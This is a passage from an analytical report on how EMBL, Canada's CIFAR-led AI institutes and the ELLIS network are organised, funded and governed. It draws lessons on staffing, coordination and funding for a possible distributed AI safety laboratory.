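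Shared services give sites a practical reason to deal with each other. The gene-editing facility in Rome makes altered mice and cell lines for scientists at all of EMBL's sites and for outsiders. In 2025 it had 26 internal and eight external projects under way. Across its sites, EMBL offers more than 40 data resources and 20 experimental services. More than 3,800 people used the experimental services in 2025.

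It is hard to tell how much research between sites all this produces, because EMBL's annual report sorts papers and grants by outside partner and doesn't count those that involved two of EMBL's own sites. EMBL's researchers published 692 papers in 2025, 628 of them with partners at institutions in member or associate member states. A count of joint work between sites would be the simplest test of whether EMBL works as one laboratory or as six good laboratories that share a payroll. An AI safety lab could keep such a count from its first year.

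### The nine-year rule

Most EMBL scientists can stay for no more than nine years. A group leader starts with a five-year contract, including six months' probation. The Scientific Advisory Committee then reviews the group's work, and a favourable review allows an extension up to the nine-year limit, which appears to apply however good the work is.

Ewan Birney, a director of the Hinxton site, argues that the rule brings in fresh ideas and spreads EMBL's expertise as people leave for other institutions. These departures also address a fear universities had in the 1960s that the laboratory would take their best people permanently. Of the former staff and trainees in EMBL's alumni network, 81.5% live in member or associate member states.

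*The benefits of the "EMBL group leader model"* (Nordic EMBL Partnership, 2020) makes a similar case. It argues that universities can offer generous conditions because they are not committing to a permanent post, and can close a line of research when it becomes outdated. It cites Emmanuelle Charpentier, whose work on the gene-editing tool CRISPR began to produce results at the partnership's institute in Umeå. It acknowledges one disadvantage, a weaker formal tie to teaching. But the partnership is promoting the model, and Charpentier's success alone does not show that a fixed-term contract made the difference.

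The nine-year rule makes EMBL lose experienced group leaders. EMBL has about 80 of them. If the rule covered them all and each stayed for the full nine years, EMBL would have to replace about nine a year, and every newcomer would need time to build a team. People who are about to leave also have less reason to start a long project with another site. Losing experience would harm a team that maintains a database or a set of AI tests more than a group built around one scientist's idea.

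EMBL makes exceptions to the rule. The biologist Peer Bork worked in Heidelberg for more than 30 years and led an EMBL unit there for 20 of them. Birney joined Hinxton after finishing a PhD around 2000 and is still there. EMBL replaces most of its researchers, but a smaller group of long-serving leaders preserves its institutional knowledge, and it would be hard to judge the rule without considering them.

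### What became of EMBL's trainees

The best evidence on people who leave EMBL concerns its PhD students and postdocs. *The changing career paths of PhDs and postdocs trained at EMBL* (Lu et al., 2023) covers 969 PhD graduates and 1,315 former postdocs who left between 1997 and 2020. Lu and colleagues searched the web for each person in 2017 and again in 2021, and found the current job of 89% of them.

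In 2021, 27.8% led an academic research group, 27.5% had other academic posts, 14.5% did research in industry and 15.3% had science-related jobs outside research. Only 4% had left science altogether. About four-fifths of those whom the researchers could trace were in Europe, and 11% were in the United States.

More recent leavers were less likely to become group leaders, even after the researchers allowed for the shorter time since their departure. The decline was similar at Stanford University. Of those who completed a PhD at EMBL between 2000 and 2005, 37% led a group by the time of the comparison, against 34% at Stanford. For 2011 to 2015, the figures were 11% and 13%. Lu and colleagues conclude that the decline probably reflects a general shortage of posts. They found that publications were the best predictor of who would lead a group. Postdocs with one first-author paper were 3.2 times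 as likely to lead a group as those with none, though this does not establish that the paper was the cause.

These results suggest that working at a six-site laboratory did not seriously disadvantage trainees, but they cannot show that it helped. The statistical models included publications, gender, nationality and supervisor seniority, but not the EMBL site where a person trained or whether their project involved a second one. The study also followed trainees rather than departing group leaders, so it provides little evidence about the nine-year rule.

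### New leaders and a new programme

EMBL has had four directors-general since the start of 2025. Edith Heard, who had led it for six years, left to run the Francis Crick Institute in London. In March 2025 Bork became interim director-general and Birney interim executive director. Both had been running sites, so Jan Korbel became interim head of Heidelberg and Jo McEntyre interim head of Hinxton. EMBL also confirmed Thomas Schneider as head of Hamburg and Cornelius Gross as head of Rome, after each had held the post temporarily.

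Bork died on 16 January 2026, and Birney led EMBL until the new director-general, Tony Hyman, arrived. Hyman, a cell biologist, had been a group leader in Heidelberg in the 1990s and later helped to found a Max Planck institute in Dresden. He started on 31 March (Bionity, *Tony Hyman starts as EMBL's Director General*, 2026). On 1 December EMBL-EBI (2026) announced that McEntyre and Birney would run the Hinxton site together.

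The five-year plan and its funding were already in place, which must have made these months easier. But the current Programme ends in 2026. Bork and Birney were preparing the next one when Bork died, and Hyman will launch it in 2027.

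## 2017 to 2026: Canada's three AI institutes and their coordinator

The leading researchers at Canada's three AI institutes, Amii, Mila and Vector, are mostly university professors, and the federal government supports many of them through CIFAR. No single AI laboratory employs researchers across the country. Canada's experience gives some idea of the British "split lab" that EMBO rejected in 1969.

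### The network that came first

CIFAR, the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, is a non-profit organisation founded in 1982. It picks large questions that cross disciplines and pays for researchers at different universities to meet and work on them. It started its first AI programme in 1983, but a later one, now called Learning in Machines and Brains, had far more influence. That programme began in 2004, when Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, started to gather researchers who shared his interest in neural networks. These learn from examples by adjusting the connections between many simple units. Few others in AI took the approach seriously at the time.

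According to a 2022 study by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department that funds CIFAR, members of such programmes serve five-year terms while keeping their university posts. CIFAR pays for regular meetings of members and invited guests, and gives members modest research funds with few conditions. Between 2016 and 2021 it ran 18 such programmes, with 600 members in 25 countries, on a budget of about C$21 million a year.

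CIFAR could keep its grants small because others paid for most of the research. Of 58 members at Canadian institutions who answered ISED's survey, 51 also received money from the federal research councils, whose combined budget was about 100 times CIFAR's. CIFAR paid for people to meet, while the councils covered salaries and equipment. Even so, 24% of the members surveyed said their research would not have happened without CIFAR, and another 63% said it might have gone ahead but would have suffered in scope, quality or timing.

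Hinton and two other members, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Yann LeCun of New York, received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, in 2019. People ISED interviewed credited CIFAR with helping to start the present wave of AI, though ISED acknowledged that many of them worked for CIFAR or had received its money. The three prizewinners might well have pursued neural networks without CIFAR, but the programme kept a small, scattered group in contact for years at little cost, and the founders of ELLIS later borrowed ideas from it.

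### The strategy of 2017 and its second phase

In its March 2017 budget, the Canadian government set aside C$125 million for a Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the first national AI strategy in the world, and chose CIFAR to run it. The main aim was to recruit leading researchers and keep those already in Canada. CIFAR assigned C$86.5 million, or 69% of the money, to a new programme of research posts, the Canada CIFAR AI Chairs.

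CIFAR announced the first 29 chairs in 2018, less than two years after the budget. EMBL's founders took more than ten years to reach the same stage. The Canadian programme had only one national government to persuade, and it built on universities that already employed many of the people it wanted to keep. By March 2021 there were 105 chairs, of whom 55 were recruits and 50 were researchers the programme had helped retain. The number of students and postdocs working under members of the three institutes rose from 504 to 1,431 in three years.

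The government renewed the strategy in April 2021 with C$443.8 million over ten years, which it divided as follows.

| Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR | C$162.2 million | Chairs, training and academic research |
| Global Innovation Clusters | C$125 million | Commercial AI projects run by groups of companies |
| Amii, Mila and Vector | C$60 million | Helping companies to develop and use AI |
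| CIFAR | C$48 million | CIFAR's other research programmes |
| Digital Research Alliance of Canada | C$40 million | Computing for AI researchers |
| Standards Council of Canada | C$8.6 million | Technical standards for AI |

Each institute could receive up to C$20 million of the commercialization money over five years, according to ISED's official summary, *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. The government added C$24 million for the three institutes in 2024.

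The second phase expanded the strategy but shifted it towards business. Commercial programmes received 42% of the funding, and academic talent 37%. CIFAR's budget for talent fell from an average of C$25 million a year to about C$16 million, although it still had first-phase money to spend, having drawn only C$66.1 million of it by March 2021. An AI safety lab that depended on an economics ministry could face the same pressure to show commercial results, and testing models for dangerous abilities would produce few such results.

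### Mila, Vector and Amii

All three institutes are non-profit organisations, separate from CIFAR and from the universities they work with. Each has its own board and chief executive. Ed Clark, a former head of one of Canada's largest banks, chairs the Vector Institute's board. The institutes sign their own agreements with the federal government and raise their own money, so CIFAR cannot close one or merge it with another.

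Two of the three institutes built on older research groups, although CIFAR (2022) described all three as new institutes that the strategy had established. Mila grew out of a laboratory that Bengio started at the Université de Montréal in 1993, and it also works with McGill University and Polytechnique Montréal. Its main strength is deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. Hugo Larochelle, a former doctoral student of Bengio's who had led research teams at Google, became scientific director in September 2025 (Hemmadi, 2025).

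Amii's history goes back almost 25 years, and its closest ties are with the University of Alberta. It is best known for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Richard Sutton, one of the field's founders, works at Amii. The institute has recently looked for researchers outside computer science who can use AI in their own subjects.

Vector was the new institute of the three. It works closely with the University of Toronto and covers machine learning more broadly, with many projects in hospitals and finance. In one recent year, its researchers published 451 papers at leading conferences and in journals.

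About half of the institutes' revenue comes from provincial governments, companies and fees for services. ISED's *Evaluation of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2.0* (2025) puts the share from outside the federal government at 47% for Amii, 52% for Vector and 53% for Mila, against a target of 50%. Amii's recent income includes C$2.7 million from Alberta for a project on AI lessons in schools, and a grant from Google's charitable arm to train college and university students. In 2020 the drug company Roche set up a joint centre for AI in health, the first to draw on the expertise of all three institutes.

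This mix of funding gives provinces and companies a stake in the institutes and keeps a single federal budget from ruining them. It would suit an AI safety lab less well, because the companies most likely to pay for AI research are often the ones whose models the lab would have to test. Google's funding of student training matters little, but if Google paid for half of a testing team, the results would be hard to trust.

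### How a professor becomes a chair

The institutes work with universities to find candidates in Canada and abroad. An institute then nominates a researcher, and CIFAR approves the appointment. ISED's later evaluation has no figures on how many nominees CIFAR turns down, so it is hard to tell how much control the institutes have over who is appointed.

A successful candidate becomes a chair for five years, with the possibility of renewal. Each chair belongs to one of the three institutes and has dedicated funding for the whole term, according to CIFAR (2025). The agreements between CIFAR and the institutes allow four kinds of spending:

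- graduate students
- a supplement to the chair's own salary
- administrative costs
- minor hardware and equipment

ISED's 2022 evaluation examined one institute's accounts for January 2019 to March 2021. Of the chairs' money, 42% went to graduate students' salaries and training, and 40% supplemented the chairs' own salaries.

The sums are modest by the standards of AI companies. *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent* (Davidson, 2026) lists 42 new and renewed chairs. The average is C$571,000 per chair, or about C$114,000 a year, though individual awards may vary. An EMBL group leader receives a salary and money for several staff, whereas a Canadian chair already has a university salary and usually other grants, and the award makes an existing post more attractive.

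A chair's tie to an institute is much looser than employment. Chairs remain professors at their universities, sometimes far from the institute. Of the 42 chairs in the 2026 announcement, nine were outside their institute's home province. Eight were Amii chairs working in British Columbia, Saskatchewan or Ontario, and the ninth was a Vector researcher in Vancouver. A safety lab could use the same arrangement to bring in people who will not move, at least for work that does not need a secure building.

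Chairs can also hold posts in industry, which ISED's interviewees named as one of the programme's attractions. Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Canada’s AI research program names final batch of professors* that the renewed chairs included David Duvenaud, who works on AI safety in Toronto, and Jeff Clune, who had recently co-founded Recursive Superintelligence, a company trying to build AI that improves itself. Its first investors valued it at US$4 billion. A general AI research programme can support both researchers, but a safety lab would need rules on co-affiliation, especially for anyone who sees another company's unreleased model.

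### What CIFAR can and cannot decide

CIFAR's main power is to approve or refuse chairs. It also runs national activities, such as summer schools and a symposium with more than 600 attendees. An annual meeting of the chairs was part of the plan by 2018, according to CIFAR's web page *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. In the first phase CIFAR passed 93% of the money to the institutes and kept 7% for administration, coordination and a programme on AI and society.

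Each institute sets its own research priorities. ISED leads the overall strategy and deals directly with each institute on its commercial work, while the Digital Research Alliance handles computing. CIFAR therefore coordinates little beyond academic research and training. Interviewees in ISED's later evaluation said that some of those involved were confused about these roles.

CIFAR can encourage work on a subject by offering funding, but it could not assign twenty chairs to test a new model next month, because the chairs work for their universities and choose their own projects. That may matter little for alignment or interpretability research, where nobody knows which ideas will succeed, but it would be a serious weakness in a body that had promised governments regular test results.

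One of CIFAR's small grants shows how a coordinator with limited powers can encourage new collaborations between institutions. According to the University of Guelph's notice to applicants, *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants*, at least two researchers must apply together. They must come from different Canadian institutions, must not belong to the same AI institute, and must never have published a paper together. One must be a current chair. A successful team receives up to C$50,000 a year for two years, and CIFAR expected to fund ten projects.

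The rule excludes partnerships that already exist. EMBL's scheme for shared postdocs has a similar purpose, but the groups it joins can be in the same city. ISED's evaluators looked at two catalyst grants. One had led to work with academics at the University of Waterloo that the recipient said would not otherwise have happened. The other recipient had gained four new partners, at McGill, Toronto, the University of British Columbia and Caltech. Two cases are too few to show how often the grants lead to new partnerships, but the scheme is cheap. Ten projects at the maximum grant cost C$1 million over two years.

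### What the federal evaluators found

The evaluation of the second phase is dated January 2025 on its cover, but the evaluators must have finished it later, because they covered the period up to 31 March 2025 and used figures for the whole financial year that ended then.

For the evaluation, ISED's audit and evaluation branch reviewed documents, published research and programme data, carried out four case studies, and surveyed companies and researchers. It sent its survey of chairs to 120 people, and 72 replied. It also interviewed 38 people: 14 executives and board members of organisations that received the money, 15 chairs and scientific advisers, six ISED managers, and three members of a CIFAR programme committee. Every interviewee therefore had a part in the strategy. The 2022 evaluators had warned that this could make answers too favourable, but the later evaluation does not list it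 among its limitations.

There were 129 chairs in 2023-24, close to the target of 135 for March 2026. That year, 310 students graduated under them, almost double the target. The institutes' researchers published between 1,164 and 1,402 peer-reviewed papers a year, against a target of 550. Targets that are so easy to beat are not very informative, and the evaluators did not compare the institutes with similar groups abroad.

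In the survey, 61% of respondents (about 44 people) had considered a post abroad. This suggests the chairs programme funded researchers who could have left, though they may not have had offers. When ISED asked a similar question for the 2022 evaluation, 39 of 52 chairs (75%) had considered going abroad. Both groups are too small for the drop from 75% to 61% to show that Canada has become more attractive since then.

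The survey also found that 65% of chairs said CIFAR's networks and programmes had influenced the direction of their research. CIFAR doesn't choose their topics, so the influence must come mostly from the people they meet and the grants on offer. When ISED asked what was most useful about the programme, 85% of chairs mentioned the freedom to recruit researchers and students, 79% contact with the institutes and 77% contact with other chairs. Only 44% mentioned the quality of interactions at meetings. Interviewees said flexible five-year funding let chairs turn quickly to new subjects, and gave AI safety as an example.

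The criticisms mostly concern coordination. Interviewees called the lack of central coordination a major gap and said the parts of the strategy coordinated mainly through informal contacts. They also said the strategy was poorly linked to other federal AI schemes, such as a separate computing programme. Much of this was outside CIFAR's control because it had no authority over those schemes. Interviewees wanted ISED to take a stronger role.

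Interviewees thought that having several small organisations let each specialise and spread projects more fairly around the country, but also led to some duplication and higher spending on management and oversight. The evaluators did not quantify either. The institutes stayed within their 15% limit for operations and maintenance, with Mila at 12%, Vector at 14% and Amii at 15%. But those figures do not include the cost of CIFAR, or of the officials in Ottawa who manage a separate agreement with each body. Interviewees complained that those officials changed often.

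Another complaint, more relevant to an international lab, was that discussion of how to develop AI responsibly had become much more international since 2021, but the strategy had no money for international work. CIFAR and the institutes paid for their work with foreign partners out of their own budgets. The evaluators recommended that ISED look for ways to support this work and improve coordination across all its AI programmes.

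### The shared computers that came late

The worst delays were in the Pan-Canadian AI Compute Environment (PAICE). In 2021 the government set aside C$40 million for it so that chairs and other AI researchers would have their own computers instead of competing with every other science for computing time. The Digital Research Alliance was to buy three systems and agree with the institutes on how to share them. The table shows how late the main steps were.

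| Step | Planned for | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Ask suppliers what they could offer | October to December 2022 | 3 months |
| Hire staff | October to December 2022 | 1 year |
| Invite bids for three systems | January to March 2023 | 1 to 1¼ years |
| Prepare the data centres | January to March 2023 | 1½ to 2 years |
| Choose the systems | April to June 2023 | 1¾ years |
| Allocate computing time | April to June 2023 | 1½ years |

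The Alliance planned to spend C$619,000 on the project in 2022-23 but spent nothing. The next year it spent C$1.2 million of a planned C$2.3 million.

ISED's evaluators found that buying the equipment caused the main delays, because many organisations were involved and suppliers had few machines available. Connecting the systems and agreeing on how to divide the GPUs, the specialised chips used to run AI models, took more time. The institutes wanted to start quickly, but ISED and the Alliance had to consider researchers across the country and added steps to make the process fair and well managed. Nobody had clearly explained these steps or their timing in advance, so the institutes could not plan around them.

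Chips were scarce everywhere in 2023, so any institution could have faced some of the delay. But the quarrel over sharing them arose because no single body could both buy the computers and decide who would use them. EMBL's director-general, by contrast, can order equipment within a budget that the member states have approved. An AI safety lab with independent sites could avoid part of the delay by agreeing on allocation rules before ordering hardware.

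While the partners were negotiating, large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, pushed researchers' need for computing far above its 2021 level, and those involved came to see PAICE as a stopgap. In 2024 the government announced a C$2 billion programme for AI computing, and interviewees urged the government to learn from the delays.

### Elite researchers and the people who left

Canada's share of top AI researchers has fallen during the strategy. ISED's evaluators cite a ranking by the Paulson Institute, an American think tank, of the countries where the top 0.5% of AI researchers work. Canada had 10% of them in 2019, second to the United States, but 3% in 2022, when it ranked sixth.

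The evaluators explain the fall by saying that Canada kept adding researchers but other countries added them faster. This is possible, but it requires very rapid growth elsewhere. Even if Canada's number of elite researchers had stayed the same, the world total would have had to more than triple in three years for Canada's share to fall from 10% to 3%. The evaluators give no headcounts, so they cannot rule out that some of the best people left, or that the ranking is unstable because the group is so small. Canadian institutions still use the higher figure. Mila's *Canada’s AI moment is now* (2026), an announcement with the consultancy Bain, put Canada's share of the world's top AI researchers at about 10%, though it may have used a broader definition of "top".

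CIFAR and the three institutes warned the government about departures in a joint letter in July 2025. According to the letter, there were 126 chairs at 17 universities in six provinces. The Canadian Press' *Experts warn Canada risks losing top researchers* (2026) reported that earlier chairs had gone to Elon Musk's company xAI, ETH Zurich and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

It is unclear how many chairs have left the programme. It had 143 in May 2026, after CIFAR announced 22 new appointments that month. If the count of 126 for the previous July was correct, at least five chairs left in between, some perhaps to retire. That would be a low rate of loss, although a few departures can matter a great deal in a group chosen for its exceptional members.

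The letter also warned that CIFAR would be unable to recruit after March 2026, halfway through a ten-year budget. A chair lasts five years and the funding ran only to 2031, so CIFAR could not make a full new award after that point without a promise of more money. Because academics look for posts nine to 12 months ahead, uncertainty about the budget was already affecting decisions in 2025. Hemmadi (2026), in *AI institutes pushed Ottawa for a $434M renewal of AI strategy*, reported that the four organisations had asked for C$434 million, including C$186 million to extend the chairs programme to 2036.

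The government left the request out of its November 2025 budget and promised a new strategy instead. CIFAR committed its last C$24 million in May 2026. Elissa Strome, who directs the strategy at CIFAR, told Hemmadi that the programme would have been in trouble if the government had not been discussing AI for the previous nine months. She said there was no gap, because every current chair had funding until at least March 2027. The Canadian institutes' budget covered a longer period than EMBL's five-year plans, but they had no regular procedure for renewing it. EMBL's members agree on a new plan as the old one ends, under rules that make it hard for a state to withdraw its money early.

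### The strategy of June 2026

The government released its new strategy, "AI for All", in June 2026. ISED's *Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* promised to raise the number of chairs "from 130 to nearly 200", which BetaKit's *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* reported as roughly 70 more chairs. But the 130 seems to be an old count. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* used the count of 143 chairs as of May 2026, which makes the increase about 57. At the average value of the May awards, 200 chairs would cost around C$23 million a year.

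The government also promised C$130 million for commercial work at the institutes, including support for researchers who want to found companies. It promised a separate C$50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute and plans to speed up immigration for skilled AI workers.

The next appointments may also change the balance between the three cities. Amii received 32 of the 42 chairs in the May 2026 round, including 20 of the 22 new ones, while Mila had five renewals and no new chair. One round is not enough to show a lasting shift, since the institutes hire at different times. Canada has no rule that divides the chairs equally, and a federation of members from different countries would probably find such an uneven split harder to accept.

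Companies will still be able to offer far more money than a chair provides, but Strome said that some leading researchers choose Canadian universities for the quality of life and the chance to join a network with varied expertise.

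## 2018 to 2026: ELLIS, a network that set out to become a treaty laboratory

ELLIS began as a plan for a machine learning laboratory modelled on EMBL. Eight years later it has 49 units and roughly 2,000 members, but no treaty and no common employer. Its founders started with the parts of the plan they could organise without governments, and the treaty laboratory has not been created.

### The letter of April 2018

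In April 2018 a group of leading European machine-learning researchers published an open letter proposing ELLIS. They were worried about losing people because American companies were trying to recruit almost all the top researchers at Europe's few leading centres, and many of the best places to do a doctorate were in North America. The Guardian's *Scientists plan huge European AI hub to compete with US* (2018) compared the plan with CERN, which helped bring physicists back to Europe after the Second World War.

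The letter, which ELLIS (2018) keeps on its website with some later additions, describes an intergovernmental organisation like EMBL. It would have laboratories in several countries, at the places already strongest in the field, and would recruit its own researchers to a single standard. Each laboratory would be about as large as a major Max Planck institute and would need around €100 million for infrastructure, plus an annual budget rising to €30 million over ten years. Five laboratories would eventually cost €150 million a year, close to the €161.7 million that EMBL's members paid in ordinary contributions in 2025.

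The ELLIS plan differed from EMBL in staffing and funding. ELLIS would offer permanent posts early in a career, whereas EMBL limits most of its scientists to nine years, because the ELLIS founders thought nothing less would compete with American offers. Each host country would pay for its own laboratory's buildings and running costs, rather than paying into one budget as EMBL's members do. The EU, host countries, foundations and companies would help fund fellowships and studentships. A government could therefore spend most of its money at home, which probably made the plan more attractive to ministries. It also gave them less reason to negotiate a treaty, since a country could build a laboratory without one.

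In June 2018 researchers from other areas of AI published their own open letter. Their initiative, now called CAIRNE, proposed investment in every kind of AI through a network of laboratories and a central facility without permanent scientific staff. The two groups agreed to endorse each other's proposals, but governments now had two plans to consider.

### What ELLIS took from EMBL and Canada

According to ELLIS, its founders set up the ELLIS Society on 6 December 2018. In a position paper two years later, ELLIS named EMBL and the Vector Institute in Toronto as its models. It wanted to take EMBL's legal form, an intergovernmental organisation that runs several institutes, and to concentrate on machine learning as Vector does. It also wanted to copy the joint posts in Toronto that let researchers divide their time between Vector and the university and teach less. ELLIS thought it would need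 such posts to attract people from the United States who would turn down even a full professorship at ETH Zurich.

CIFAR's early network was cheaper to copy, since it gave each fellow C$30,000 a year and held two workshops annually. ELLIS's founders believed that this network had given machine learning a political voice in Canada, and that this voice had led to the national strategy and its three institutes. They set out to build a similar network in Europe while looking for money for institutes.

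Their plan had three pillars: research programmes for fellows, a doctoral programme, and a network of local units and larger institutes.

### Research programmes

Each research programme brings together people in different countries who work on the same subject. ELLIS started 11 programmes in 2019, with more than 100 fellows, after Yoshua Bengio and CIFAR helped review the proposals. ELLIS now has 16, on subjects such as robot learning, health and climate science. The programme on robust machine learning studies how to make systems reliable in conditions unlike those they were trained in, which also concerns AI safety researchers.

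The programmes have had much less money than their founders wanted. ELLIS's *Leading European AI scientists issue a call to action* (2019) asked governments for €2 million a year for each programme. By 2021, ELLIS was asking anyone who proposed a programme to find the travel money for at least two workshops a year. Its annual report for 2025 described seven programme workshops, fewer than one for every two programmes. A Max Planck institute and the German state of Baden-Württemberg helped pay for that year's workshops. In September 2025, ELLIS began reviewing how well the programmes were working.

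### Two supervisors in two countries

The doctoral programme has grown faster. Every student has two supervisors and spends at least six months with the second one. Most students join the academic track, which requires the supervisors to be in different European countries.

| Track | Supervisors | Must they be in different countries? | Share of those admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | Two at academic institutions | Yes | 84% |
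| Industry | One at an academic institution, one at a company | No | 13% |
| Interdisciplinary | One in machine learning, one in an unrelated field | No | 3% |

The exchange is shorter than the founders intended in their 2018 letter, which called for at least a year at a second site. But the programme has grown beyond the initial network of 200 students they hoped for in 2019. At the end of 2025 it had 431 students and six postdocs. By comparison, EMBL had 235 doctoral students that year.

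Most students apply through an annual competition, which drew 2,111 complete applications for 2025–26 and usually accepts fewer than one in ten. ELLIS members nominate the others, who have already published as first author at a leading venue. In 2025, 74 new students entered through the competition and 29 through nomination.

A distributed AI safety lab could copy this programme at modest cost, since it requires no new building. Students who spend half a year in another group learn methods that are hard to pick up from papers. Exchanges would be harder to arrange for students who need to work with a company's unreleased model, because both sites would need permission to use it.

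### The 2019 call for units

In September 2019 ELLIS invited universities and research institutes to propose local units. The institutions and their funders had to promise in writing to support a unit for at least five years. Each unit needed at least €500,000 a year for faculty salaries and €1 million for everything else. ELLIS also expected each unit to spend €300,000 a year on the network, for example on a coordinator, visitors, joint events or doctoral students.

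The €300,000 in the 2020 position paper is part of the €1.5 million, although the paper mentions it afterwards as if it were extra. When ELLIS (2019) announced the first units, it explained that they would reserve 20% of the €1.5 million, which is €300,000, for network activities.

The table shows the minimum commitments for the 17 units that ELLIS announced in December 2019 and the 30 that, according to ELLIS (2021), it officially launched in September 2020.

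| | One unit | 17 units | 30 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total per year | €1.5 million | €25.5 million | €45 million |
| Part for network activities | €0.3 million | €5.1 million | €9 million |
| Total over five years | €7.5 million | €127.5 million | €225 million |

The first 17 units promised well over €200 million for five years, far above the minimum of €127.5 million. The host institutions kept the money instead of pooling it in a central budget, and each unit decided how to spend its own, including the part for the network. Units could also count company funding, research grants and money they already had. The total therefore reflects the size of the groups that joined, and it is unclear how much of it was new.

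The ELLIS (2025) call no longer mentions the €300,000. If all 49 current units paid their €20,000 annual fee in cash, they would provide €980,000 a year, about 0.6% of EMBL's ordinary member contributions. Some may pay less because ELLIS also accepts contributions in kind.

### Reviewers from other countries

The 2018 letter proposed that researchers from other countries choose the fellows in each country. The founders wanted to apply the same standard everywhere and to protect fellows from pressure to appoint colleagues at home.

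ELLIS applied this rule to its units. The first call brought 28 proposals from 13 countries, and scientists from other countries wrote all the reviews. ELLIS admitted 17 units, in ten European countries and Israel. Some of the other proposals, including Cambridge's, were still under review.

The procedure is now more formal. According to ELLIS guidelines, at least three ELLIS Fellows from other countries review each proposal, a committee makes a recommendation, and the ELLIS board decides. Even a candidate for ordinary membership needs the support of two existing members whose nationality and country of work both differ from the candidate's.

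Foreign reviewers can prevent national favouritism, but they cannot make the process fully independent, because researchers in one field often know each other across borders. ELLIS expects the people in a proposed unit to have at least five links with ELLIS members, such as joint papers or projects. A good group with few contacts in the network therefore starts at a disadvantage. It can apply to become an associate unit, which requires only a plan for building such links, but an existing unit must support it.

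For an AI safety lab, the rule would be an easy way to reassure small member states that large ones were not appointing their own people. It would help less with posts that require a security clearance.

### Why the treaty has not come about

In their April 2019 call to action, the founders acknowledged that a laboratory like EMBL would require a strong commitment from national governments and coordination between them. They asked interested countries to form a working group and proposed setting up units in the meantime.

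In 2020 ELLIS was still proposing a working group. Its position paper called the path to an intergovernmental organisation "more complex" than the other two pillars and listed four possible routes:

- a working group of the most interested countries
- expansion of existing partnerships, such as the one between the Max Planck Society and ETH Zurich
- money from regions that might move faster than national governments
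- private donations

Only the first route led directly to a treaty. The other three could produce research and even buildings without one, and ELLIS made most of its progress through them. In its 2019 call for units, ELLIS described its long-term vision as a joint European laboratory similar to EMBL. In its 2025 call, it gave its long-term goal as a set of world-class institutes, each at the centre of a local group of AI organisations, and did not mention EMBL or a treaty.

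EMBL also grew out of a network, but governments funded that network jointly and so had a regular forum for negotiation. ELLIS has no such forum, because its units get their money from their own hosts and funders, and researchers govern the society. Founders who want an AI safety network to become a treaty organisation would probably need to include governments from the start.

The founders also wrote in 2018 that existing funding structures were too slow and that ELLIS should start that year. EMBL had started slowly, which made it an awkward model for founders who feared losing their colleagues within months.

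EMBL has since become a partner of ELLIS. EMBL's *Bridging artificial intelligence and the life sciences* reports that EMBL scientists in Heidelberg founded an ELLIS unit with the German Cancer Research Center and Heidelberg University. In January 2025 EMBL and ELLIS signed an agreement to cooperate on research and training.

### The institutes in Tübingen and Finland

ELLIS has two institutes, which are closer to the laboratories in the original letter. The first is in Tübingen, in the state of Baden-Württemberg, whose leader had endorsed several of the letter's proposals. In January 2022 ELLIS announced that the Hector Foundation, a private German charity, would provide €100 million over ten years. The institute opened in 2023. The donation comes to €10 million a year, a third of the annual budget the founders had wanted each laboratory to reach, so an institute of the planned size would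 also need other large funders.

The second institute officially opened in Finland in November 2025. It grew out of the ELLIS unit in Helsinki, and its funders include the Finnish education ministry and Foundation PS, a private foundation set up by the AI entrepreneur Peter Sarlin. Its researchers can use LUMI, one of Europe's large public supercomputers. More than ten universities take part, including Helsinki, Jyväskylä and Lapland, so the institute is distributed within one country.

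Both institutes are independent centres. A scientist who moved from Tübingen to Finland would change employer, unlike an EMBL scientist who moved from Hamburg to Rome. If the Hector Foundation stopped paying in 2032, no treaty would oblige other countries to help. But neither institute had to wait for a dozen parliaments to approve it.

### What the board can decide

The ELLIS Society is a non-profit association under German law, with its seat in Tübingen. Its members elect a nine-person board for two-year terms, and each board member must come from a different European country. Every member of the society has one vote. About a fifth of the members work in Germany, so researchers there have many more votes than those in a small country, but they can hold only one board seat.

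The board sets the society's strategy, approves its main policies, oversees its finances and appoints the committee that runs it day to day. It also makes the final decision on new units, so it can control who uses the ELLIS name. It cannot reassign a unit's staff or take over its budget. Like CIFAR, it could not order researchers to test a new AI model.

ELLIS currently lists 49 units, one associate unit and two institutes in 21 countries, with 178 associated institutions. At the end of 2025 it had 408 Fellows, who are senior researchers, and 153 Scholars, who are earlier in their careers. Only 39% of its 1,942 members belonged to a unit or institute, and the rest had joined as individuals.

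In April 2026 ELLIS (2026) announced that it had renewed 25 units after their first five years. It judged the units on their achievements and plans, the strength of their teams, participation in the doctoral programme, gender balance, service to the society, and joint work with the rest of the network.

ELLIS did not say how many units had applied or whether any had failed. Thirty units started in September 2020, but this does not show that ELLIS dropped five, because some may have been in a different process. The units in Prague and Copenhagen, for instance, expanded to cover Czechia and Denmark. It is hard to tell whether the review is a real test without knowing how many units it refused.

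### One unit across eight institutions

The unit in North Rhine-Westphalia, Germany's most populous state, is one result of the 2025 decision to let units extend beyond a single city. ELLIS lists a director at the University of Bonn and seven co-directors, at Aachen, Cologne, Dortmund, Bielefeld, Jülich, Paderborn and Bochum.

The unit held its opening event in October 2026. According to ELLIS, it brings together more than 40 research leaders, far above the minimum of five, and over 300 doctoral students and postdocs. It plans to work on large AI models that anyone can download and study, and on uses of machine learning in robotics and farming. Universität Bonn says the partners will share access to large computing systems in the region.

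The North Rhine-Westphalia unit is far from the original idea of a unit as a place where researchers meet every day. ELLIS still argues that units keep talent from being scattered across isolated institutions, but this one is spread over eight cities. A wide unit can include good researchers who would be too few to form their own, but it can also become so large that members know only the people in their own building. The unit lists one coordinator, in Bonn, to keep all eight partners in touch.

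### Does the network change research?

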